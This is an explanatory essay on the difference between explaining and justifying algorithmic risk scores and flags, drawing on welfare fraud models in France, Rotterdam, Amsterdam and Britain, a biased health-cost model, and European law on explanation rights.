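# Telling whether a model's ranking or flag is justified or only clearly presented

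## How a model produces a ranking or a flag

Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers often have more cases than their staff can examine closely, and many use a model to choose which cases to examine first. A model here is a rule or computer program that takes in recorded information about a case and returns a number, called the score. A ranking lists the cases in order of their scores. A flag marks a case whose score reaches a set level, called the threshold.

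The practice is about a century old. *FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on building such scores, traces it back at least to Burgess, whose work on parole gave each prisoner between 0 and 21 points for criminal history and demographics and converted the total into a probability of success after release. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) lists current uses, including predicting death in intensive care, reoffending and loan default. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is also testing a model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions.

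Staff usually receive the result with a display, such as a chart or a short written reason. An accurate display explains how the result came about, but an explanation alone is not a justification, which requires adequate reasons for accepting the result and acting on it.

### One claim and its chart

Suppose a city wants to pick benefit claims for review. Its model takes in three pieces of information about each claim: how many forms the claimant sent in late, how many times the claimant changed address, and whether the city has investigated the claimant before. Each piece is a feature. The rule that combines them is short:

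score = 2 × late forms + 1 × address changes + 3 if the city investigated the claimant before

The numbers 2, 1 and 3 are the weights, and the city flags every claim that scores 5 or more.

Claimant A sent one form late, never moved, and went through an investigation some years ago. That makes 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, and the claim gets a flag. Claimant B sent two forms late, never moved, and has no earlier investigation on file. That makes 4 + 0 + 0 = 4, and the claim goes through without review. The caseworker who opens A's file sees this:

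```
CLAIM A                                        points
Late forms: 1               ██████               2
Address changes: 0                               0
Earlier investigation: yes  █████████            3

Score                       ███████████████      5
Threshold                   ███████████████      5    FLAG
```

Every number in the chart is correct, and the caseworker can check the sum in a few seconds. But the chart doesn't show why an earlier investigation counts for 3, what outcome the city trained the model to predict, or why the threshold is 5.

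Before the chart existed, people chose the target (the outcome to predict), the training cases (the past files to learn from), the features, the weights and the threshold. Real agencies make the same five choices, and a few have published theirs or given them to journalists.

### Past cases and the target

Most models get their weights from past cases. The agency gathers files whose outcome it already knows and puts them in a table, one row per file. A row might record two late forms, no address change, no earlier investigation, and an overpayment found. The last entry is the target, the others are features, and the whole table is the training data. A computer then searches for weights that give high scores to the rows where the outcome occurred and low scores to the rest. The agency can then apply those weights to a new claim whose outcome is still unknown.

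The target a model is trained to predict has to be something that somebody recorded. A city that wants to catch wrong payments may have records only of whether an investigator reported an overpayment, or whether a caseworker thought the file deserved a closer look. The same features can get different weights depending on which of these the model is trained to predict.

France's family-benefits offices, the Caf, pay 13.8 million households a month and use a model to help choose whom to check. The model's target is an overpayment of at least €600 in total that lasted at least six months, according to Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The minimum duration is meant to keep inspectors from spending time on overpayments that would have been corrected without them. The target excludes underpayments, although they make up a quarter of the sums that the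 agency's checks correct. Caf's reason is that, by its estimate, 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments.

*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes a model built to predict whether a welfare application was "investigation worthy". Rotterdam's training data instead sorted welfare recipients into "yes fraud" and "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label was too strong, because it also covered people who had broken a rule unintentionally, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*.

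The agencies also selected their training cases differently. Caf checks 6,000 randomly chosen files each year, and it trained its current model on two years of these files, 18% of which met the target. Amsterdam and Rotterdam trained on people they had already investigated, which can skew the data towards whoever investigators used to pick.

### Features and weights

The number of features a model uses varies widely. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency scored more than 350,000 students with a rule that used three features: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. The rule was easy to apply, but *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) says it "lacked justification". Amsterdam's model used 15 features. Rotterdam's used 315, including caseworkers' comments on a person's physical appearance. Sources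 can also disagree about which features a model used. Rotterdam's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, lists age among the information the model did not process, while Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model file, names age as an input.

Caf documents its selection of features in some detail. It kept a sensitive feature only if benefit law could explain a link between that feature and overpayments. It therefore removed the claimant's sex and address but kept the presence of a child over 19, because entitlements change at about that age. It removed nationality even though the law sets special conditions for foreign claimants. The agency also excluded claimants' phone calls and website logins, and any record of earlier checks or disputes. That last kind of information carries the largest weight in the city's rule for A and B.

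Weights come from experts, data, or a mixture of the two. Doctors use a score called CHADS2 to estimate the risk of stroke, and a panel of experts set its points: 2 for a previous stroke or minor stroke, and 1 each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. A table then converts the total into a risk, from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6. Expert weights can also have very little evidence to support them. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities scored benefit recipients with a spreadsheet, the *fraudescorekaart*, that included working as a taxi driver among its risk indicators. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found no scientific evidence for the spreadsheet's variables or weights.

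The usual way to get weights from data, at least for a simple model, is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, together with a constant, to get a raw score s. It then converts s into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A raw score of 0 becomes 50%, a raw score of 2 becomes 88%, and a raw score of −2 becomes 12%. Since a higher raw score always gives a higher percentage, the conversion doesn't change the order of the cases. The older French benefits model used these two steps, according to a text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. It added up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 to get a raw score, then converted that into a risk score from 0 to 1.

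For its current model Caf publishes the weights as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and in a logistic regression they equal e^s. Adding to the raw score therefore multiplies the odds. A household that receives more than €250 a month in *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people on low wages, has 2.7 times the odds of a household that receives none, other things equal; a file in the hands of a legal guardian has 0.3 times the odds of one without. On the additive scale those figures are weights of about +1.0 and −1.2. (They come from the version with 17 features, which covers the months before the state began to pre-fill claimants' income declarations. A second version, with 11 features, covers the months since.)

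Staff who work without a computer need rounder numbers, so designers have often fitted a regression and then rounded its weights to whole points. Ustun and Rudin instead search directly for the small whole-number weights that fit the data best. Any of these procedures, or a committee, could have produced the 2, 1 and 3 in the city's rule, and A's chart would look the same in each case.

### From scores to a list or a flag

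Caf calculates a score for every household every month and gives its inspectors a list in descending order of score. Inspectors do not have to start at the top, because they also use other information and plan an efficient route for home visits. Rotterdam, which stopped using its model at the beginning of 2022, ranked all its welfare recipients and referred the top 10 percent for investigation, except for people it had investigated recently. Amsterdam instead used a fixed threshold and sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

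A fixed threshold and a fixed share can treat the same claim differently. Under the city's threshold of 5, A's flag depends on A's score alone, and the reviewers' workload varies with the claims that come in. If the city instead told its reviewers to take the top two claims each week, the workload would stay constant, but A would not be reviewed in any week when two other claimants scored 6 and 7. Whole-number points also produce ties. A claimant with two late forms, one change of address and no earlier investigation also scores 5, and if only one place were left, the city would need another rule to choose between that claimant and A.

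Someone has to choose the cut-off, even when the scores are probabilities. Whether a 56% risk should trigger an investigation depends on how many investigators there are and how much harm a needless investigation does.

A flag is usually a recommendation. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that people call such systems decision tools even though they only produce suggestions that staff may ignore. They add that this doesn't make the decisions any less consequential. In Amsterdam, flagged applications went to investigators instead of being rejected automatically. The investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting, or visit their homes.

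### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

The city's whole model fits on one line. Anyone with the rule and A's file can reproduce the score and work out what it would have been with one fewer late form. Computer scientists call such a model interpretable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes it as a model whose designers have restricted its form so that people can use it or so that it fits what they know about the field. Some models are easier to read than others. Rudin cites a limit of about seven items, give or take two, on what a person can hold in mind at once. Caf's 17 features exceed that limit, but a patient reader with the published table could still follow how each one changes the score.

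Rotterdam's model instead consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree used a person's data to answer up to nine questions, such as "Is your gender female?", and the answers determined the tree's value for that person. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones, and the software combined the 500 values into a score between 0 and 1. No caseworker could calculate this score by hand, and a printout of all the trees would not help much.

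For models like this, developers use a separate method to explain the score after the model has produced it. A common form of explanation, called an attribution, gives each feature a share of the credit for the score. Tajouri and colleagues work through an invented loan application with SHAP, a widely used attribution method. The explanation starts from the model's average output, here 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3, and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.8, which equals the model's score. The bank refuses the loan because the score is above its threshold.

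LIME, another method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the complex model on each copy, and fits a small linear formula to the resulting scores. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation for this applicant. They describe how the model behaves for similar applications and may not hold for an applicant with a very different file.

A bar chart of the loan explanation would look much like A's chart, but its numbers come from a different process. In A's chart, the model added the 2, 0 and 3 to get 5. In the loan example, a second calculation produced the 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, and the complex model may have reached 0.8 by steps that look nothing like a sum of three features. A reader of such a chart therefore depends on the explanation being faithful, which means that it accurately represents what the model did.

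Language models, the technology behind chatbots, now rank and flag cases too. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes how employers use them to filter and order job applicants. These models can also write reasons for a result in ordinary prose.

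## Why an accurate explanation is not yet a justification

Writers on automated decisions distinguish explanation from justification in different ways, and they disagree about how much a justification depends on an explanation.

### Two definitions and a French case

Tajouri and colleagues define an explanation as an account of the process that led to a decision. Its purpose is to help someone understand what actually happened. A justification offers reasons meant to establish that the decision was legitimate, and these must be reasons that the person affected "can find reasonable".

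Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income is below the level needed to cover the instalments safely. That explains the refusal, but she can believe it and still ask who set the level. To justify the refusal, the bank would also have to describe its lending policy: that it set the level from statistical models and regulatory guidelines, that it wants to keep people out of debts they can't repay, and that it will review borderline cases when newer income figures arrive. She may still dislike the outcome, but she would then have reasons she can assess.

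A definition that relies on what people find reasonable has a weakness, because an inadequate reason can still persuade people, and only an adequate reason justifies a result. In Tajouri and colleagues' own example, a company rejects every job applicant who lives outside an affluent neighbourhood and says that it hires locally to support the local economy. Many people would accept that explanation, even if the company's real purpose were to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants.

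The case study is Parcoursup, the national platform through which French school-leavers have applied to university since 2018. Its predecessor often drew lots between equally good candidates in crowded subjects such as medicine and law, a practice that had no legal basis. Parcoursup uses the Gale-Shapley algorithm, a standard procedure for matching two groups by their preferences. But universities and their departments set their own criteria for assessing applicants, and some assess them by hand while others use local algorithms.

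Refused applicants file about 23,000 appeals a year with the regional education authorities. Some course heads receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons within a short period, and applicants often get a standard letter back. The ministry can describe the matching algorithm and argue that the platform complies with the law, but neither answers applicants with very good marks, who believe that merit should earn them the course they want and ask why it didn't.

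A master's programme may record that a refused candidate reached a "satisfactory level" and the successful ones an "excellent level". One law programme's director admitted that in practice it selected candidates by grades, although the regulations forbid this. In such a case the recorded reason is also a poor explanation, because it hides how the department chose.

Most of this testimony comes from a book by two other researchers, and nobody tested whether better reasons would have satisfied the people who were refused. Some of those people would no doubt reject a good reason. Their complaints are evidence that explanations don't give people everything they ask for, but not that any particular refusal was wrong.

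### The argument, tested on claimant A

The general argument is short:

1. An accurate explanation of a result correctly describes how the result came about.
2. People can describe a bad procedure as accurately as a good one.
3. A result is justified only if there are adequate reasons to accept it and act on it, and a bad procedure does not supply them.
4. So an accurate explanation is not enough to justify a result.

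The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, support this premise with a hypothetical rule for allocating donor organs. The rule is simple and transparent, and it weighs factors that society accepts, except that it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Understanding exactly how the rule works would make people trust it less.

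The flag on claimant A is harder to judge because nothing in A's chart looks absurd. Three of A's five points come from the earlier investigation. The rule gives those points to anyone the city has investigated, whatever the investigators found, so A may have received them despite having done nothing wrong.

The weight of 3 could have been reached in more than one way. Perhaps the city checks a random sample of files every year, as the French benefits agency does, and found that, among claimants with the same late forms and address changes, those with an earlier investigation had received overpayments far more often. Or perhaps investigators spent years concentrating on one housing estate. People on the estate would then have most of the investigations on file and, because investigators kept looking there, most of the recorded overpayments too. A computer that derives weights from those records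 could also arrive at 3.

A's chart would be identical and correct under both histories. In one, the city has at least the beginnings of a good reason to review A's claim, while in the other it flags A largely because of where A lives. The explanation cannot be what justifies the flag, because it would be the same whether or not the city had good reasons for flagging A.

Whether a fuller explanation than the chart would close the gap depends on what it adds. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a crash, asks why it happened, and receives a report on the forces acting on the wheel hub and the molecules of the central barrier. The report may be entirely true, but the driver wanted to know why a wheel came off a car that Ford had serviced the month before.

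They make the same complaint about an imaginary Facebook tool that lets users change their recorded gender, location or likes and watch their News Feed change. Users would learn what the ranking responds to, but not why the company made engagement one of its main measures.

An account of how the city arrived at the 3 would be much more useful to A than more detail about the sum. It might supply the missing reasons or reveal that there were none. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives the real example of Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, and Lazar concludes that it applied rules "it had no business applying". The explanation was valuable because it showed that the debts lacked a justification.

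### Rules that people can read but cannot judge

Most people will agree that a claimant whom the city has already investigated once deserves a second look. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people usually move from a description of a model to a judgment of it in this way, by intuition and without noticing the step.

They separate two properties that critics of algorithms often confuse. An inscrutable model cannot be understood even when people can inspect it; Rotterdam's 500 decision trees nearly fit this description. A nonintuitive model may be readable, but it relies on statistical relationships that people cannot reason about intuitively. Suppose the city's computer had added a fourth term to the rule, 2 points for any claim submitted on a Thursday. A caseworker could apply it immediately, but nobody could tell from the term itself whether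 the Thursday pattern had a real cause, such as one careless office sending in its forms that day, or was an accident of the training data.

People need a sensible description of an inscrutable model's rules, but when a model is nonintuitive they need to know why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas find that technical methods and laws, including the American credit law that makes lenders give reasons for a refusal, deal almost entirely with inscrutability. An organisation can therefore comply fully with the law and still leave everyone unable to judge whether its rules are defensible.

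Intuition is enough to reject the red sports car, but it can't help us assess what Selbst and Barocas call "true patterns that exceed human imagination", which are the main reason to use machine learning. It can also approve too much, as it may with A's 3 points. Selbst and Barocas instead propose documenting how the developers built the model, including the options they considered and rejected and the constraints they worked under. This is clearly better than relying on intuitive approval. But a careful team that documents its work well can still be wrong about Thursdays, and finding out would require checking new claims regardless of their scores.

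### Whether a result can be justified when nobody understands the model

An understandable result may be unjustified, and Babic and colleagues argue that a result can also be justified without being understandable. They point out that people rely on paracetamol although scientists still don't fully know how it works. Clinical trials and credible regulators can give patients good grounds to trust a drug without an explanation of its mechanism.

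Their argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because it is an easy way to get tested for a disease he may have caught. That explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. They also point to American appeal judges, who assess the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion without trying to discover what really moved the judge.

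Babic and colleagues think people affected by a model need normative reasons. A patient placed low on a kidney waiting list should hear about medical need, how likely a transplant is to succeed, and the expected years of life for each patient. A chart from an attribution method such as SHAP gives the patient no such reasons, and in their view it doesn't reliably show how the model worked either. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can readily understand it. They would still use a simple, readable model wherever one works. They also want people to do the moral reasoning, which is a problem for any plan to have a language model write the justifications.

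Two of their examples suggest that explanation and justification are less separate than this. They concede that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeal judge, so what influenced the decision-maker is sometimes relevant. They also imagine a flu outbreak in which a hospital treats the sickest patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may be sound if the White patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Finding out which is true requires an explanation of how the refusals came about, though not necessarily of the model's internal calculations.

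In an earlier paper, Lazar replies more generally that people who hold power over others must have good aims, follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise that power. A justification of the outcome covers only the aims. Lazar adds a publicity requirement that reasonably competent members of the community be able to determine that the powerful are acting legitimately and with authority.

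To support this, Lazar describes a town that has a computer secretly appoint 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a resident to pick up litter. The town did choose this constable, but the constable can't show it, and Lazar argues that the town has therefore failed to give the constable authority. A city that flagged the right claims for reasons nobody outside could check would be in a similar position.

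Lazar thinks that agencies owe explanations mainly to the public as a whole, so a city need not explain every flag as long as it could if asked. If publishing the explanation would help people game the system, the city can give it to elected representatives instead. The explanation must include the rules applied, the training data, how easily a small change would alter the results, and who was responsible. A city could provide most of this even for a model whose decision trees no human could follow.

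Reliability matters a great deal, but the city's procedure could be unfair even if its flags were nearly always right. Suppose 95 of every 100 flagged claims contain an overpayment, but the city lets through claimants with exactly A's record if they live in a wealthier district. The 95 did receive too much money, but they can still object that the city spared others in the same position. The accuracy figure wouldn't reveal this, and the written reasons could hide it too. A's file might cite the earlier investigation, while the file of a claimant from the wealthier district might note that there was only one late form. Each reason sounds sensible on its own, so an auditor would need to compare the files to see the unequal treatment.

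Lazar accepts that opacity can be tolerable in medicine, because trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Paracetamol, the best example for the converse claim, meets these conditions well, so Lazar would allow it anyway. Benefit checks meet them poorly, because a city learns little about the claims it never reviews, and a claimant's interests often differ from the city's. It seems that a flag can still be justified when nobody can follow the model's arithmetic, provided that outsiders can find out what the model predicts, what its results depend on and how often it is wrong.

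### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Tajouri and colleagues observe that fully automated decisions are relatively rare, but the EU's Court of Justice has read the rule broadly. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, cites a 2023 ruling about the credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that an automated credit score already counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone. A's flag might therefore qualify if caseworkers nearly always followed it and if selection for a review were a significant enough effect.

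In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision (Court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The judgment requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (quoted in datenschutz-notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*), but not to hand over the algorithm. If the company believes the information includes a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the competing interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on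 credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the company did. The right to challenge the decision brings the law closer to requiring justification, since a customer needs to know the grounds for a score to contest it. But nothing in that wording requires the company to show that its principles are good.

Under Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, people significantly and adversely affected by a decision also have the right to ask for a clear explanation of the role certain high-risk AI systems played in it and of the decision's main elements. Legislators changed the Act's timetable in 2026, so Article 86 may not apply yet.

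Neither law expressly requires a justification. Tajouri and colleagues find no such requirement in the GDPR, and they note that the AI Act refers to accountability but doesn't use the word "justification". Gillis and Simons, however, think the GDPR and its official guidance together contain tools for making institutions justify how they design and use their systems, above all to regulators, who have powers and expertise that individuals lack. Both readings may be right about the text, but a justification that the city gives to a regulator is much less useful to A than one A could demand.

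### Conditions for a justified result

To justify the flag on A, the city would have to establish several things about the model and how it uses the score:

- The target is suitable. If the city cares about wrong payments, the outcome that the model predicts should be wrong payments or something close to them. Investigators' suspicions would not do without further evidence.
- The order is stable. Other choices that are just as defensible should leave A above B. If an earlier investigation counted for 2 points instead of 3, A would score 4, level with B, and would not get a flag.
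- The result depends on acceptable inputs. A's flag should not turn on A's neighbourhood, or on an investigation that found nothing.
- The scores match outcomes. If the city takes a score of 5 to mean a 30% chance of an overpayment, about 30% of the claims that score 5 should contain one.
- Someone has defended the costs of the threshold. A threshold of 5 means some needless reviews and some missed overpayments, and an official should be able to give reasons for accepting that balance.

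These are working conditions, not a legal test, and a city may have strong evidence for one and hardly any for another. They also leave out Lazar's question of authority, so a model could meet all of them even if the agency using it had no right to do so.

Faithfulness is not on the list because it is a condition on the explanation rather than the flag. Suppose the city's model met every condition, but a software error produced a chart that credited A's flag to changes of address. The chart would be false, but the city's reasons for reviewing the claim would be as good as before. Likewise, a faithful chart would not justify a flag that was based on a bad target.

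An unfaithful chart does harm by misleading the people who rely on it. A would prepare to argue about addresses, and the caseworker would look for the wrong documents. The city could also lose evidence it needs. Suppose its only reason to believe that the model ignores neighbourhood is that the chart has no bar for it. If the chart is unfaithful, the city no longer knows whether the flag depends on acceptable inputs, even if it does.

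## Whether the score measures the right thing

A model can predict its target perfectly and still rank people in the wrong order. Suppose a hospital has one place left on a programme for its sickest patients, and it ranks them by a model's prediction of what their care will cost next year. One patient has five serious conditions but lives far from any clinic, so her care will cost only $4,000. Another has three conditions and sees specialists every month, so her care will cost $9,000. Even if the model predicts both costs exactly, the second patient gets the place because her care costs more, although she is healthier.

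### The target and the quantity of interest

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' vocabulary for this problem to models that score people. A construct is something people care about but can't observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Operationalising a construct means choosing what to record and assuming how it relates to the construct, so that the construct can be given a number. For a city that reviews benefit claims, the construct might be wrong payment, and the operationalisation might be an overpayment that an investigator reported. Construct validity is how meaningful and useful the resulting numbers are as measurements of the construct.

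Even a simple measure like monthly income can mislead when every payment is recorded correctly. Universal Credit depends on a claimant's earnings, and the British system added up the wages that arrived within a one-month window, starting when the person made the claim. Human Rights Watch pointed out that someone who received one month's salary of £1,000 on 30 March and the next on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and could lose benefit as a result.

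All measurements contain some error, and averaging many of them removes it only if the errors cancel out. An unbiased ruler sometimes reads high and sometimes low, so the average of many readings approaches a person's true height. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do it more often and by a larger amount, so averaging more profiles won't remove the error. Similarly, if investigators overlook more errors in some neighbourhoods than in others, adding more past cases won't correct the bias.

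The usual way of testing a model can't detect a bad target. Developers hold back some past cases, have the model predict their outcomes, and count how often it is right. But the held-back cases use the same target as the training cases, so a model built to predict cost will pass if it predicts cost accurately, even if cost is the wrong target.

Jacobs and Wallach would also test the assumptions behind the target. An auditor can ask what the target leaves out or wrongly includes. COMPAS, a score used in the American justice system, treats people as having reoffended if police arrest them again within two years. This includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. An auditor can also compare the score with another measure of the same thing. One teacher, Sarah Wysocki, got a low score from a model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results, although her principal, colleagues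 and pupils' parents thought highly of her. Agreement between two measures is less informative if they share a fault. For example, COMPAS would probably agree with any other score that relies on arrests.

Checking a score against other facts about the same people, ones the model never used, is often more revealing. Even then, construct validity is "always a matter of degree", so the result is not a simple pass or fail.

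### Cost in place of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) made a comparison of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They examined a widely used commercial model, typical of those that American health systems buy to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The model affected millions of patients.

In Jacobs and Wallach's reconstruction, the designers of such models wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need for care. The designers then used cost as a proxy for need, because a model can predict future costs from past ones.

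Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score had measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill, but the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. This happened because Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on White patients with similar illnesses. The model reproduced this difference in spending, and the hospitals read it as a difference in need. Cost had looked like a good proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy.

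Of the patients the model selected for extra help, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise that share to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but Obermeyer and colleagues describe it as the effect of remedying the disparity. It is therefore safer to read the figure as the size of the problem than as a forecast of what any particular new target would achieve. Ragnedda and Ruiu still describe the fault itself well when they say the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing". They also warn that auditors who start work only after an institution has chosen its objective may end up certifying an unequal policy.

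The same score might have suited a finance department planning next year's budget. A score can be valid for one use and not for another, so a hospital learns very little from a developer's general assurance that a model "works".

### How past checks skew the records

The hospitals had cost records for all their patients, but benefit offices often know the outcome only for the claims they checked. This can distort a target even when it is the right one to predict.

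Take two districts with 1,000 claims each. Each has 50 claims that contain an error. The office checks 400 claims at random in the first district and 100 in the second:

| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims that contain an error | 50 | 50 |
| Claims the office checks | 400 | 100 |
| Errors it finds | 20 | 5 |
| Errors found, as a share of all claims | 2% | 0.5% |
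| Errors found, as a share of checked claims | 5% | 5% |

If the office records every unchecked claim as correct, District 1 looks four times as risky as District 2. The claims are equally risky, and the difference comes entirely from where the office sent its staff. A model trained on these records would give people in District 1 higher scores, and it would still pass a test on held-back cases from the same records.

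The skew can also sustain itself. Suppose the office divides next year's 500 checks in proportion to the errors on record. District 1 again gets 400, and District 2 gets 100. If the claims are similar to last year's, the office will again find about 20 errors in District 1 and 5 in District 2, which will seem to confirm the old figures.

Training only on checked claims solves the problem here, but only because the office chose which claims to check at random within each district. The checks found errors in 20 of 400 claims in District 1 and 5 of 100 in District 2, which is 5% in both. If staff in District 2 had instead used their 100 checks to follow up tip-offs and found 15 errors, a model trained on the checked claims would treat District 2 as three times as risky as District 1, at 15% against 5%, although each district would still have 50 errors in 1,000 claims.

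### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Both Dutch cities' training data came from past investigations, so tip-offs and old habits of suspicion could have skewed it in this way. Rotterdam used 12,707 earlier investigations and scored roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, according to a WIRED story that PS News (2023) reprinted. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that the features included marital status, and Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* adds address, mental health history and hobbies. Clothing and fluency in Dutch also affected the ranking. Some of these have no obvious connection to whether a payment is correct.

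Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model from the city, which also accidentally handed over the training data. The journalists rebuilt the system and tested how it scored people. According to their account on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website, it discriminated by ethnicity and gender, and its flaws made it inaccurate as well as unfair. Single mothers with migrant backgrounds were among the people it singled out. Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in AI ethics, told the reporters that it was essentially "random guessing", according to Lighthouse Reports.

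The city had stopped using the model by then. According to WIRED, government-backed external auditors had found that citizens couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of the data could bias its results.

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid the same outcome. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a five-year project that cost hundreds of thousands of euros. The city hired consultants, spoke to academics and chose an explainable model over more opaque ones. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the city reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others on the finished model.

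Amsterdam then ran a pilot on real applications, and the model was still biased. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says that the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women. A project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund also mentions bias against women in the pilot. The model was no more effective than the caseworkers, and the city shelved it in autumn 2024.

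To audit the pilot, Lighthouse Reports needed data on how the model had scored real people, but the GDPR barred the city from sharing it. The journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the data and returned only aggregate results. Other agencies could copy this arrangement, since it lets outsiders test a model without seeing anyone's file.

Neither case isolates the target as the cause of the failure, because poor features, or live applicants who differed from the people in the training data, could also have contributed. But neither reweighting nor the city's choice of a readable model changed what Amsterdam's model predicted, which was whether an application was worth investigating. If that label came largely from investigators' own judgments, a model trained on it had little chance of finding wrong payments they would have missed.

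### The British trial

In November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was still testing its model for choosing which Universal Credit claims get a Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether a claim is accurate. IBTimes UK reported that month that researchers were warning that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

A month earlier, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The department gave no figures and replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This doesn't contradict the trial, because a review of a claim's accuracy isn't a fraud investigation. But it shows how much can depend on what an outcome is called,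 and the same applies to a model's target.

The department has several outcomes to choose from. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives its estimates for all benefits and the state pension in 2025–26:

| What went wrong | Estimated amount |
|---|---|
| Overpayment where staff suspect fraud | £6.8 billion |
| Overpayment through a claimant's honest mistake | £2.0 billion |
| Overpayment through an official mistake | £1.1 billion |
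| Underpayment through an official mistake | £1.2 billion |
| Money a claimant missed through their own mistake | £3.7 billion |

A model that predicts suspected fraud would flag cases in the first row, while a model that predicts any overpayment would flag cases in the first three. Neither would find the underpayments in the last two rows, which total £4.9 billion. Claimants deserve to know which of these outcomes the new model predicts.

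Even the official labels can be disputed. When a claimant doesn't properly declare income from another benefit, the department sometimes records the overpayment as "claimant error", even though its own records show the other benefit. The head of the National Audit Office considers this the department's error. The department estimated that, across the benefits it measured that year, it had overpaid £62 million by failing to take account of income from other benefits. A model trained on the "claimant error" label would reproduce the department's view of who was at fault.

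Existing reviews provide a baseline for the trial. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that staff found 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25 to be incorrect, a lower share than the department expected. The other 80% of reviews were of people whose claims were correct. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect millions of claimants to be reviewed in the coming years.

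### How to check a target

Developers can compare candidate targets before choosing one by training a separate model for each, using the same past cases and features, and checking who ranks near the top of each list. A hospital might try next year's cost, the number of active illnesses, and emergency admissions. If much the same patients top all three lists, the choice of target makes little difference. Otherwise, staff can read the files of the patients whose ranks changed most and judge which list ranked them correctly. The targets need to differ in kind, since models trained on three measures of spending could produce similar lists that are all wrong.

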